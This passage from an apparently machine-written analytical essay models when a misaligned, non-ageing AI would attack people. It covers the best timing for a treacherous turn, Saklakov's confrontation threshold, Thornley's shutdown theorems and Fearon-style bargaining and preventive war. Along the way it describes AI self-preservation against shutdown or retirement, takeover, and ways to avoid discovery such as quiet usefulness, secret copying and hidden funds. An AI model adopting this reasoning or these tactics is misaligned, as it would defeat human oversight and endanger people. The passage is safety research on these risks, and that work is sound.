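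The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment. He thinks a very powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it to below one in a billion. He worries more about conflict between several AIs. Moving a few days faster adds almost nothing to their collective gains, but it could give one of them a much larger share. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

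Christiano's estimate is about an AI that is already in charge. A system still hiding in a company's data centre cannot stop anyone from building a rival, however much of its resources it is willing to use. So a second superintelligence is a more serious threat before a takeover than after one, even though Soares raised it to explain what would happen after. In 2026, Anthropic released five Opus models newer than Opus 4.5 before announcing in November that it would retire Opus 4.5.

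Rivals can make waiting less worthwhile for an AI even if they aren't hostile to it in particular. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier lab that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. It could keep up its pretence and join in, but by then many systems with different values would be competing for power, and it might get a small share or nothing.

An AI can reduce its risk of discovery by doing nothing suspicious, but then it makes few preparations. Copying itself to an outside server or hiding money would improve its chances but leave evidence. Developers can also set traps by giving a model what looks like a genuine chance to escape and recording what it does. Better inspection tools could expose even a system that has never misbehaved, and investigators could run them on old records. The risk of discovery probably grows with time, as the risk of death does for an ageing person.

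### Calculating the best moment

*Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that an AI would compare the rate at which its goal decays with the rate at which its chances improve. Suppose an attempt at time t would succeed with probability p(t). Let d be the combined yearly rate at which delay reduces the value of trying. It includes the hazard rate, any discount rate and any loss from changes to the goal. As in Yaari's treatment of uncertain lifetimes, these simply add together. From today's point of view, planning to act at time t is worth

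e^(−dt) × p(t)

times the value of winning. Differentiating this and setting the result to zero gives

p′(t)/p(t) = d

where p′(t) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. The AI should keep waiting as long as its chance of success is growing by a larger percentage each year than d, and act when the two are equal.

For an illustration, let p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.2t), with t in years. The AI has no chance at the start, an 18% chance after one year, 63% after five and 86% after ten. The condition then gives a best moment of

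t* = 5 × ln(1 + 0.2/d)

and the chance of success at that moment is 0.2/(0.2 + d). The numbers in the table are invented and do not forecast anything. The last two columns treat d as consisting entirely of hazard.

| d per year | Best wait | Chance of success if it tries | Chance it lasts that long | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 29% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 years | 67% | 58% | 38% |
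| 0.02 | 12 years | 91% | 79% | 72% |
| 10^(−10) | 107 years | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The AI in the top row should attack even though it expects to fail about seven times in ten, because it would lose more than it gained by preparing for another year. The AI in the third row is much closer to what defenders of the argument from agelessness have in mind, but it also eventually attacks, with a far better chance of winning.

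A fixed retirement date changes the result. If an AI knows that it has exactly 14 months and faces no other danger, it should wait until the end, when its chance of success will be about 21%. If it faces a constant hazard that gives it 14 months on average instead, it should act after about a year, and its overall chance is only 8%. So the advance notice of retirement that developers give for their customers' benefit would also help an AI that was planning an attack.

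The same calculation shows a drawback to preserving weights. Suppose fear of retirement accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 in the top row, and a promise of preservation removes that fear completely. The AI then moves to the second row, where it waits more than three years longer but its overall chance of success rises from 12% to 38%. The promise helps people only if they find the problem during the extra years, or if the promise leaves the AI content enough not to attack.

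Success in this example depends only on the ratio between the danger, d, and the speed of preparation. An AI that prepares half as fast improves its chance of success if doing so cuts d by more than half. This would favour quiet methods, such as being useful and waiting for people to hand over responsibility, rather than secret copying.

However, much depends on the assumed curve for the AI's chance of winning, which rises steadily towards certainty, as if people did nothing to defend themselves for a century. A system with no chance of winning now has no reason to attack yet, however high its hazard. Even a perfectly patient AI should act by the third year if its chances will peak then and fall afterwards as defences improve.

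### The cosmic cost of delay

The bottom row of the table describes an AI that fears no interference, has no discount rate and wants as much of the universe as it can reach. Even this AI loses something by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom observed that stars are constantly burning their fuel, so any delay in settling space wastes a vast amount of potential. But he argued that those who care about that potential should still put safety far ahead of speed, because the resources will last for billions of years and even a tiny improvement in the chance of getting them is worth a very long delay.

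The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. Toby Ord estimates that the share of reachable galaxies lost each year is on the order of one part in several billion, which is why the illustration uses a rate near 10^(−10). Bostrom was thinking about humanity, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips. At that rate, a thirty-year delay would lose it three billionths of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. If waiting raised its chance of success by one in a million, it could wait about ten thousand years before the loss outweighed the gain.

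In the exchange over *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano uses the small size of this loss to argue that a victorious AI might spare people. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion by more like a month than a year, so even a slight preference for human survival would outweigh the delay. Soares argues the opposite, suggesting that burning the biosphere for energy could let an AI's probes reach galaxies they would otherwise miss. Even a slight gain would be reason enough for an AI with no concern for people. Each argument holds on its own assumptions, and the two men disagree over whether an AI would care about people even a little.

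In this example, even an AI that loses very little by waiting should stop waiting after a century, because by then its chance of failure has fallen below one in a billion and further delay would barely reduce it. Each time d becomes ten times smaller, the best wait grows by only about eleven and a half years.

The century is best read as an upper limit. With a hazard of one in a million per year, the best wait falls to about 61 years, and cosmic losses no longer matter. An AI that people could still switch off would face a much higher hazard than that. If its hazard were as low as 10^(−10) per year, it would already be so secure that it would have little to gain by hiding.

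### Speed, caution and modest goals

Faster thinking can shorten the wait by speeding up preparation. If the AI in the third row of the table, with d at 0.02, prepared ten times as fast, its best wait would fall from 12 years to 2.3, and its chance of success would rise to 99%. It would act sooner because it was ready sooner, and its lack of ageing would be irrelevant. But faster thinking cannot shorten every delay. Factories take time to build, and experienced engineers take years to retire. If preparation stayed slow while the AI discounted by its own thinking time, a tenfold increase in thinking speed could raise d from 0.02 to 0.2. It would then act after 3.5 years instead of 12, with a lower chance of success, 50%.

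Caution works through what the AI stands to lose. The calculation so far has assumed that its present position is worth nothing. Suppose instead that carrying on as it is, with all the dangers that involves, is worth a fraction s of what control would be worth, and that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. The condition for the best moment becomes

p′(t) = d × (p(t) − s)

When d and s are both 0.5, the AI waits 5.1 years instead of 1.7 and attacks with a 64% chance of success instead of 29%.

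Risk aversion can greatly raise s. Suppose an AI expects to make a million paperclips if it carries on, a trillion if it takes control, and only one if it tries and fails. If it values paperclips in proportion to their number, its present position is worth a millionth as much as control and hardly restrains it. If it values every tenfold increase equally, a million is six tenfold increases above one paperclip and a trillion is twelve, so s is about one half. Risk aversion doesn't restrain an AI that expects to lose everything anyway, such as one that will be deleted tomorrow, because it has nothing to protect by waiting.

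Satiable goals, which an AI can achieve almost completely with modest means, push s close to 1. Carlsmith contrasts two paperclip makers. One wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it could make 10^70 after a takeover, compared with at most a dozen in training, so even a small chance of takeover looks worth years of pretending. The other wants to make at least one paperclip. It can do that today, and would use a galaxy's resources only to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that many people could use a billion dollars but do not try to start billion-dollar companies, because trying is costly and usually fails.

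A short time horizon can also remove a model's incentive to scheme. In another of his examples, a model cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but will have no chance to escape for at least a year, so it gains nothing by scheming to escape. But rapid progress in AI could give it a chance to escape within those six months. A short horizon is therefore less reassuring when capability is growing quickly.

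The AI in this model never attacks in one case, when people can permanently hold its chance of success below s. For example, an AI that values its present position at 95% of control would always do better to carry on than to gamble on a 90% chance of success. This partly supports the argument from agelessness, but the AI holds back because it is nearly satisfied and humans are well defended, rather than because it has a long life. It would no longer have reason to hold back if those defences failed. Carlsmith observes that many people who would never run for president would accept the office if somebody handed it to them, and a nearly satisfied AI might likewise take control once doing so was easy and almost certain to work.

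## How a long horizon can make confrontation more attractive

An AI that doesn't age has less reason to attack soon, because it loses little by waiting. But it also has a longer future to lose if it is shut down, which gives it more reason to get rid of anyone able to shut it down. The argument from agelessness includes only the first effect.

A longer horizon can greatly increase how much a ruler would give up to destroy his rivals. Suppose he values each year in power equally, and each year has a 1% chance of being killed by rivals and a 2.5% chance of dying from other causes. He can expect about 29 more years if he tolerates the rivals and 40 if he destroys them, so he should be willing to give up as much as 11 years in power to destroy them. Now suppose he stopped ageing and could expect 1,400 years without the rivals but only 93 with them. He should then be willing to give up about 1,300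 years to destroy them, although they are no more dangerous than before.

### Confronting or complying

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when a misaligned AI would do better by confronting people than by complying with them. In the model, the AI earns a fixed reward at each time step for continuing its work. It values a reward n steps away at gⁿ times what the same reward would be worth now, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. A patient AI has a g close to 1.

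As long as the AI complies, people permanently shut it down with probability p at each step. If it confronts them, it always wins. It gives up a one-off amount C in doing so, then collects its reward forever with no risk of shutdown. A misaligned AI in this model has no aversion to harming people, so C covers only practical losses, such as the resources it uses in the fight.

With C measured in steps' worth of reward, the AI should confront people whenever C is below

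C* = g/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − p))

The term g/(1 − g) is the value of collecting the reward forever from the next step on, and the amount subtracted is the value of complying. In Saklakov's main example, g is 0.99 and p is 1%. The threshold is then 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to end a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. With g at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up only about 3.7 steps' worth. An AI with g at 0.5 should comply even when it has a 50% chance of shutdown at every step and would lose only one step's reward by fighting, because it cares little about the steps after that. If confrontation carries no other penalty, the AI should choose it when g is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk.

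The effect of patience is easier to see in a simplified version, in which the AI also collects its reward on the step when it confronts people. Complying is then worth 1/(1 − g(1 − p)) and confronting is worth 1/(1 − g) − C. In the table, the risk of shutdown stays at 1% per step.

| Discount factor g | Value of complying | Value of confronting | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 − C | 0.02 |
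| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 − C | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 − C | 50 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 − C | 909 |

However patient the AI becomes, complying is worth at most 100 steps of reward, because that is how long it can expect to run before people shut it down. The value of confronting has no such limit.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the AI a horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is a century if each step lasts a year and under two minutes if each lasts a second. Similarly, if a step were a day, a 1% risk of shutdown per step would add up to a 97% chance of shutdown within a year.

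### Whether peace can be stable

Saklakov also draws broader conclusions that are less secure than the threshold. One is that for almost all reward functions, a misaligned AI eventually has an incentive to remove the risk of shutdown. This rests on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which holds that in many environments the best strategy for most goals avoids states that cut off future options. But an AI that wants to avoid shutdown may still accept it if it would lose too much by resisting. By Saklakov's own formula, the AI in the main example should comply if confrontation would lose it 50 steps, however misaligned it is. Thorstad also objects that Turner's theorem describes what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values, which is little help in predicting how an agent with particular values will behave.

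Another of Saklakov's theorems is that an aligned AI never confronts people. This is true by construction, because the model represents alignment as a penalty for confrontation that exceeds any possible gain.

The last theorem adds people as a second player, who can trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively. Each side knows the other's incentives. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last because neither side would do better by changing course. If the AI would gain or break even, Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace, and that either the AI attacks or people foresee the attack and shut it down first. Including the break-even case is a mistake under the usual definition of equilibrium, because if the AI had nothing to gain by attacking and people had nothing to gain by shutting it down, both could leave things as they are. The mistake hardly matters in practice, because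 the AI is very unlikely to be exactly indifferent.

The assumption that each side knows the other's incentives matters much more. Saklakov argues in the same paper that it may be impossible to check whether a complex AI would gain by confrontation, because the calculation could be intractable. If so, people might trust a hostile system or shut down a harmless one, and the theorem covers neither case.

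The theorem also leaves out bargaining and treats the risk of shutdown as fixed. If people credibly cut that risk from 1% to 0.1% per step, the AI in the main example would give up only 8 steps of reward to escape it, instead of almost 49.

### When the AI can wait

In the model, the AI either confronts people immediately or never does. Saklakov explains in a footnote that waiting would only add to the AI's risk of being shut down, because the model assumes that confrontation is certain to succeed and sets the AI back by the same amount whenever it happens. These assumptions exclude the treacherous turn, in which an AI waits because it would probably lose if it acted now.

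The simplified version can include waiting and failure. Suppose an attack now has a 60% chance of success, and an attack 20 steps from now has a 95% chance. The AI loses 5 steps of reward in either attack, and if the attack fails, people shut the AI down for good. The AI earns its usual reward while it waits, if it survives. These numbers are invented, and the table gives the value of each plan in steps of reward.

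| Discount factor g | Risk of shutdown per step | Never attack | Attack now | Wait 20 steps, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 55.0 | 76.8 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 595 | 776 |
| 0.999 | 5% | 19.6 | 595 | 345 |

The impatient AI in the top row should never attack. With the same 1% risk of shutdown, the two more patient AIs should wait and then attack. If the AI in the second row had to choose between attacking now and never attacking, it would attack now and fail four times in ten. A model that leaves out the option to wait therefore gets both the timing of the attack and its likely outcome wrong. In the bottom row, a higher risk of shutdown makes the most patient AI attack immediately.

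A long horizon therefore gives the AI a motive to attack, while the timing depends more on the risk of shutdown, as in the earlier calculation of the best moment to act. A patient AI facing little danger has no need to hurry, as defenders of the argument from agelessness say, but patience can also be the reason it attacks at all.

Saklakov's assumption that the AI always wins makes confrontation look too attractive. But Saklakov also assumes that the AI earns the same reward per step after a takeover as before it, so that all it gains is safety, and this makes confrontation look less attractive than it should. A paperclip maker might produce a thousand times as much once it controlled the world's factories. If g is 0.99, the risk of shutdown is 1% and attacking doesn't itself reduce the AI's reward, such an AI should attack even with a 0.05% chance of success, if that is the best chance it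 will ever get. With g at 0.5, it should attack with a 0.1% chance, provided that the extra paperclips start arriving on the next step. A short horizon therefore protects much less against confrontation when a takeover would raise the AI's reward quickly.

### Patience and the shutdown button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a related conclusion without assuming any particular discount factor. In *The shutdown problem*, he looks for a way to design agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. The third deals with patience and has four premises:

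- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Pareto Indifference: if two courses of events bring the agent the same utility at every step, and the button is pressed at the same step in both, the agent is indifferent between them.

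The agent must also be patient enough to accept less now for more later in at least one case. Thornley thinks an agent without even this much patience would be useless and would strike people as "flailing wildly".

He illustrates the theorem with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it also has no preference about whether an idle step comes before shutdown, it must prefer finding nothing, then 101 facts, and then shutting down, to finding 50 facts and shutting down immediately. So it would give up 50 facts at the first step to stop anyone pressing the button at the second.

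The general proof follows the same pattern. By Completeness, the agent prefers to continue, prefers to shut down or is indifferent. If it prefers to continue, patience and Transitivity imply that it would accept some earlier loss to prevent the button press. If it prefers to shut down, they imply that it would accept some earlier loss to cause the press. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The more patient the agent, the greater the loss it would accept. Patience also makes agents more useful, so developers face a trade-off between getting good work out of an agent and being able to switch it off.

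The theorem applies only in some cases, and an agent willing to make some sacrifice to keep its shutdown button from being pressed would not necessarily wage open war. It could argue with its operator or hide a fault instead. But a more patient agent would also find methods that require greater sacrifices worthwhile, and a takeover might be one of them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises another of Thornley's theorems, which holds that an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running and still stop when asked. The request would be evidence that something was going badly wrong, and the AI might also care about respecting what people want. Applied to the theorem about patience,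 the point about respect amounts to rejecting Pareto Indifference. The AI might prefer a course of events in which it did not disobey an order to one in which it did, even if both had equal results at every step.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but he doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that had learned not to block the button might build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Its aversion might also be too weak to keep it from tampering when an unusually good opportunity arose. He thinks a patient agent would give up more to find methods that its training had not covered.

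Thorstad replies that an AI could fail to do everything people want and still be nowhere near causing a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop. He writes that his dog sometimes disobeys him, but "he will not eat me". He is right that Thornley's theorems do not show how little an AI would care about people. But the comparison is not very reassuring, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and have no similar experience with powerful AI.

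One way to avoid this problem is to train agents to be impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones. Thornley calls this promising, although it makes the agent less useful. People would also have to ensure that tampering always requires a bigger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

Another way is to give up Completeness. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect five coins than four in a ten-step game, but has no preference between a short game and a long one. They score neutrality as

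−Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's run lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent makes each equally likely and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A separate score for usefulness measures what share of the coins available in a run of that length the agent collects. The trained agents did almost as well as possible on both scores in small grid-shaped worlds.

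Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a large loss. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins, whereas a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If one coin is within reach in the short game, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins and the ordinary agent gets 2, though both score perfectly for usefulness. If the agent could collect 100 coins in the long game, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary agent would get 100.

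That is a serious drawback when a longer run is plainly better, but people could avoid much of it by deciding how long the agent runs, which is the purpose of an off switch. An agent that is truly neutral about the length of its run also has no reason to fight for a longer one, so its lack of ageing would no longer make confrontation more attractive. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also makes incomplete preferences part of its approach to safety. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another, so they can precisely express Saklakov's idea that an aligned AI would treat confrontation as infinitely bad.

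### Agents that plan over long periods

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They are particularly worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards. The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) quotes their example of an agent that receives money as its reward and learns to maximise the profits of an online shop.

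Cohen and colleagues start with an advanced agent that aims to get as much reward as possible over a long period. People control the reward, and at some point they withhold it. If the agent could secure the reward for itself, it would get more by removing people's control over it, and a planner far better than any human would notice this. Cohen and colleagues think long-term planners built without reinforcement learning would have the same incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

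An agent's horizon affects how much it would do to keep its reward. An agent that cared only about the next minute would have little reason to guard its reward against interference next year. But it might still seize the reward if it could do so within that minute, so limiting an agent's horizon does not remove every incentive to cheat.

Cohen and colleagues also think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers want to know whether an AI would escape human control if it could, but giving it a real chance to escape might allow it to succeed. A fake chance is safer, but a capable agent might recognise it and behave well. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict the resources needed to build such agents instead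 of waiting for one to fail a test.

The proposal directly addresses the link between a long horizon and confrontation. But if Thornley is right about usefulness, it would ban many of the agents that companies most want to build. Regulators would also struggle to define the banned systems. A company could run a series of agents for one day each, with each leaving notes for the next, and together they might carry out a ten-year plan even though no single agent planned beyond its own day.

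### Whether training produces long horizons

These arguments apply only to an AI whose goals extend far into the future, and being able to last a long time does not guarantee such goals. A model's weights could survive for centuries, but if the model's only goal is to finish its current task, it has no reason to value the extra time.

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to have long horizons. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes and measures them over longer periods. The commenter's extreme example is a system trained on something like a company's share price, taking many actions every second over several years. A system that learned to raise the price over that period would probably have to sacrifice some early gains for later ones. Developers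 also have a commercial reason to train for long horizons, since customers will pay more for an AI that can manage a long project than for one that needs new instructions every hour.

The conclusion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists long-term planning among the abilities that leading AI systems are rapidly developing. It adds that agents are "inherently selected for self-preservation". But an agent can plan far ahead without caring about the distant future. For example, a financial adviser can plan a client's retirement forty years ahead while caring only about this year's fee.

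One argument against expecting AIs to have long horizons is that training does not directly favour them. If developers score a model at the end of a one-hour task, a goal that extends beyond the hour earns no more points than a simple wish to do the task well. But training may not remove the longer-term goal either, as with a scheming AI's goals, so developers cannot tell from the scores which kind of goal the model has learned.

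A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) implies that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently patient AI will probably resist shutdown. Thorstad explains that they consider an AI in a situation absent from its training, where it can either shut down or move to states that it can revisit indefinitely. Any goal that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on, if the AI is patient enough, by swapping the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to one of those states. When there are many such states, only a small minority of goals favour shutting down. So if training is equally likely to produce any goal that performs perfectly in training, the AI will probably resist.

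Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and knows from experience with other people's property not to steal it. Models also learn general features of situations in training, so an AI that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes probably won't steal an albino one. Similarly, an AI that has learned to obey familiar requests to stop could also obey an unfamiliar one. This kind of generalisation is imperfect, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to what models learn.

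Even if all the goals were equally likely, the theorem would not show that training produces long horizons, because it assumes a patient AI. Thorstad's objection doesn't show that horizons will stay short either, since a model could generalise a habit of planning for next month to planning for next year. Tests of current models' stated time preferences provide some evidence, but a model's preference between money now and money later may not reveal how far ahead its goals extend.

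A model trained only on short tasks seems fairly unlikely to care much about the distant future, but one trained to run a business for years may well.

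## Shifting power, bargaining and striking first

In Saklakov's model, an AI either complies with people or fights them. The two sides could also make a deal. Political scientists who study war usually start from that option, because fighting destroys things that both sides would rather share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight instead of settling. None of his answers requires either side to be short of time.

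### The range of possible bargains

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. The bargains that both sides prefer to war give A a share between

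p − a and p + b

The width of this range equals the total value the war would destroy, so some acceptable bargain exists whenever fighting would destroy anything of value. A weak side can expect a small share, but its weakness alone doesn't cause a war.

This result assumes that the sides can divide the prize, which seems doubtful when they disagree about whether an AI stays switched on. Fearon replies that they can usually compensate each other in some other way, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the sides can't divide the prize, there are agreements both would prefer to fighting, such as a lottery with the same odds as the war. But the loser of the lottery might refuse to accept the result.

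### What each side hides

The range can disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If war costs each side $20 and both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Less extreme overconfidence also eliminates the range if the sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%, as when each gives itself a 75% chance.

Rational opponents could avoid this by comparing what they know, but Fearon points out that each gains by exaggerating its strength. If Japan had announced before the war of 1904 that its forces were better than Russia thought, Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

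A hypothetical AI could face the same difficulty. Suppose the prize and costs are as before, and the AI has either a 20% or a 60% chance of beating people in a fight, but only the AI knows which. A weak AI would settle for almost nothing, while a strong one would insist on $40. People could offer $40 and keep $60 for certain. If they offer almost nothing, they keep nearly $100 when the AI is weak, but fight a war worth $20 to them when it is strong. If they think there is a 25% chance that it is strong, the low offer is worth about $80 on average, so they should make it despite the risk of war. The strong AI cannot prevent this by declaring its strength, because a weak one would say the same. It could prove its strength by breaking into a secure server, but that would reveal the vulnerability, which people could then fix.

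Better information can make conflict more likely. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more confident about what Hitler wanted. Tools that reveal an AI's goals could likewise convince people to shut it down rather than accommodate it. That would be a good reason to build the tools, but it would also give a misaligned AI a reason to act before the tools work.

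### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The danger depends on how much striking first helps. If it raises a side's chance of winning from 25% to 75%, each side in the example above would expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

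Expecting to deal with each other for many years does not help the gunslingers avoid violence, because the victim of a successful ambush cannot retaliate. This is a problem for Hall's suggestion that an AI with an endless future would behave well to protect its reputation. Such an AI has more to gain from lasting cooperation, but a good reputation is no use to an AI that has been deleted.

An expected shift in power creates a related problem. Suppose people and an AI share $100 every year. If they fight, each pays $200 once, and the winner takes the whole $100 every year from then on. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so $100 a year forever is worth $1,000 today. The AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 60% chance next year.

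Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 200 = $500 to people. If they wait, the AI can later offer them only the least they would accept rather than fight, which is 0.4 × 1,000 − 200 = $200, or $180 today. The most it can offer in compensation is all of this year's $100. Waiting is therefore worth at most $280 to people, so they should attack.

Yet both sides would do better with a permanent split of $70 a year for people and $30 for the AI. That split would be worth $700 to people and $300 to the AI, compared with $500 and $100 from war. The agreement fails because the AI could demand $80 a year once it was stronger, and nobody could hold it to $30.

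The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Fearon's explanation of preventive war, in which a declining side attacks a rising one before the balance changes. In his model, the declining side should attack when

gp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − g)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, g is the discount factor, and c is the declining side's cost of war, measured in years' worth of the whole prize. As g approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the left-hand side approaches the full change in power. A very patient side should therefore fight to prevent even a modest lasting decline. A side with g at 0.5 would value the $100 a year at only $200 in total, so a war costing $200 could never be worth fighting. In this model, a longer horizon makes a preventive attack more likely, which is the opposite of what the argument from agelessness predicts.

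Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack. Powell describes a different motive that also grows with patience. A side that must pay for defences forever may find it cheaper to try to remove the threat. Defences costing $10 a year add up to $100 for a side with a discount factor of 0.9, but $1,000 for a more patient side with a discount factor of 0.99.

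### Who would be in a hurry

If AI systems are gaining power, people are the declining side and have reason to act while they can still win. Their attack could be as simple as deleting a file. A rising AI would want peace for now, so it might hide its abilities or promise moderation, like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Fearon notes that a rising side may also gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this makes its rival less anxious to attack. An AI could accept a limit on its computing power for that reason, if people could check that it was complying.

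The AI is instead the side losing power if oversight is improving or a new model is about to replace it. People might sincerely promise to look after its interests, but once replaced, it couldn't make them keep their word. Even so, expecting to lose power isn't enough to make an attack worthwhile. If the AI in the example had only a 10% chance of winning today, fighting would be worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 200 = −$100 to it, so it should not attack even if its chance would be zero tomorrow.

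People may be losing power to AI systems in general while each AI model loses its chance to act when the next one replaces it. Both sides then have a reason to move early, even though AI models, unlike people, do not age.

Such fears can lead to war indirectly, by making leaders take more risks. Fearon discusses the German leaders of 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army but seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. He thinks the fear of decline, probably combined with other causes, made them more willing to run a serious risk of war. An AI approaching retirement might similarly take more risks, such as secretly copying itself, without deciding to fight openly.

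### Would AI and humanity go to war?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems. His argument has five main premises:

1. Companies will build AIs with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's and the ability to reason strategically.
2. Such AIs could act together on a large enough scale to fight a war.
3. The two sides would be likely to disagree about who would win.
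4. AI power would probably grow in ways that prevent the sides from trusting a bargain.
5. If fighting began, the sides would lack the shared limits that keep many human wars from becoming total.

He concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally. He restricts the argument to AIs of roughly human-level power because the model is of little use for a much stronger AI, which might not negotiate with humans at all.

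Goldstein imagines AIs acting collectively, first through labour strikes, then by pooling money through digital currencies, and eventually by paying for their own police. They could also fight a civil or guerrilla war without a government. Identical copies of one system might need much less organisation because they would already share a goal.

Goldstein argues that people and AIs could disagree about who would win a war, starting with the difficulty of measuring what AIs can do. Nobody knows how to convert a test score into odds of victory. There has never been a war between people and AIs, biological weapons may be useless against machines, and researchers have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals. Goldstein recognises that shared ignorance would not necessarily produce disagreement, but he adds that the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently, and that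 many people may assume AIs will always be obedient tools. This last possibility seems the most plausible, and people who are certain they would win will see no reason to offer the AIs anything.

The premise about growing power rests on three trends. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help to improve AI. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational opponents can manage gradual shifts in power by bargaining, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. Some disputes would also be about power itself, such as whether an AI accepts an off-switch or whether people allow it a little self-improvement. The side that concedes would be weaker in every later negotiation.

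The last premise concerns how destructive a war would be. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by relying on conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs. AIs' data centres may also be inside human cities.

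Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, and more trade between people and AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. His own argument about disputes over power counts against this proposal, because a territory with its own computers and factories would strengthen the AIs in the next negotiation. Another suggestion is to build AIs with many different designs, which would make it harder for them to unite against people but would also leave nobody able to agree to peace on behalf of them all.

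The argument gives good reason to think that several known causes of war would be present together, but it does not show how probable war is. Human rivals often distrust each other and disagree about their relative strength without fighting. The analogy with states is weakest for today's AI systems, because their developers can switch them off and have little need to bargain with them.

### Property and contracts for AIs

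*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also bases a legal proposal on trade. It begins with a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative, and the basic result depends only on their order.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
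| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

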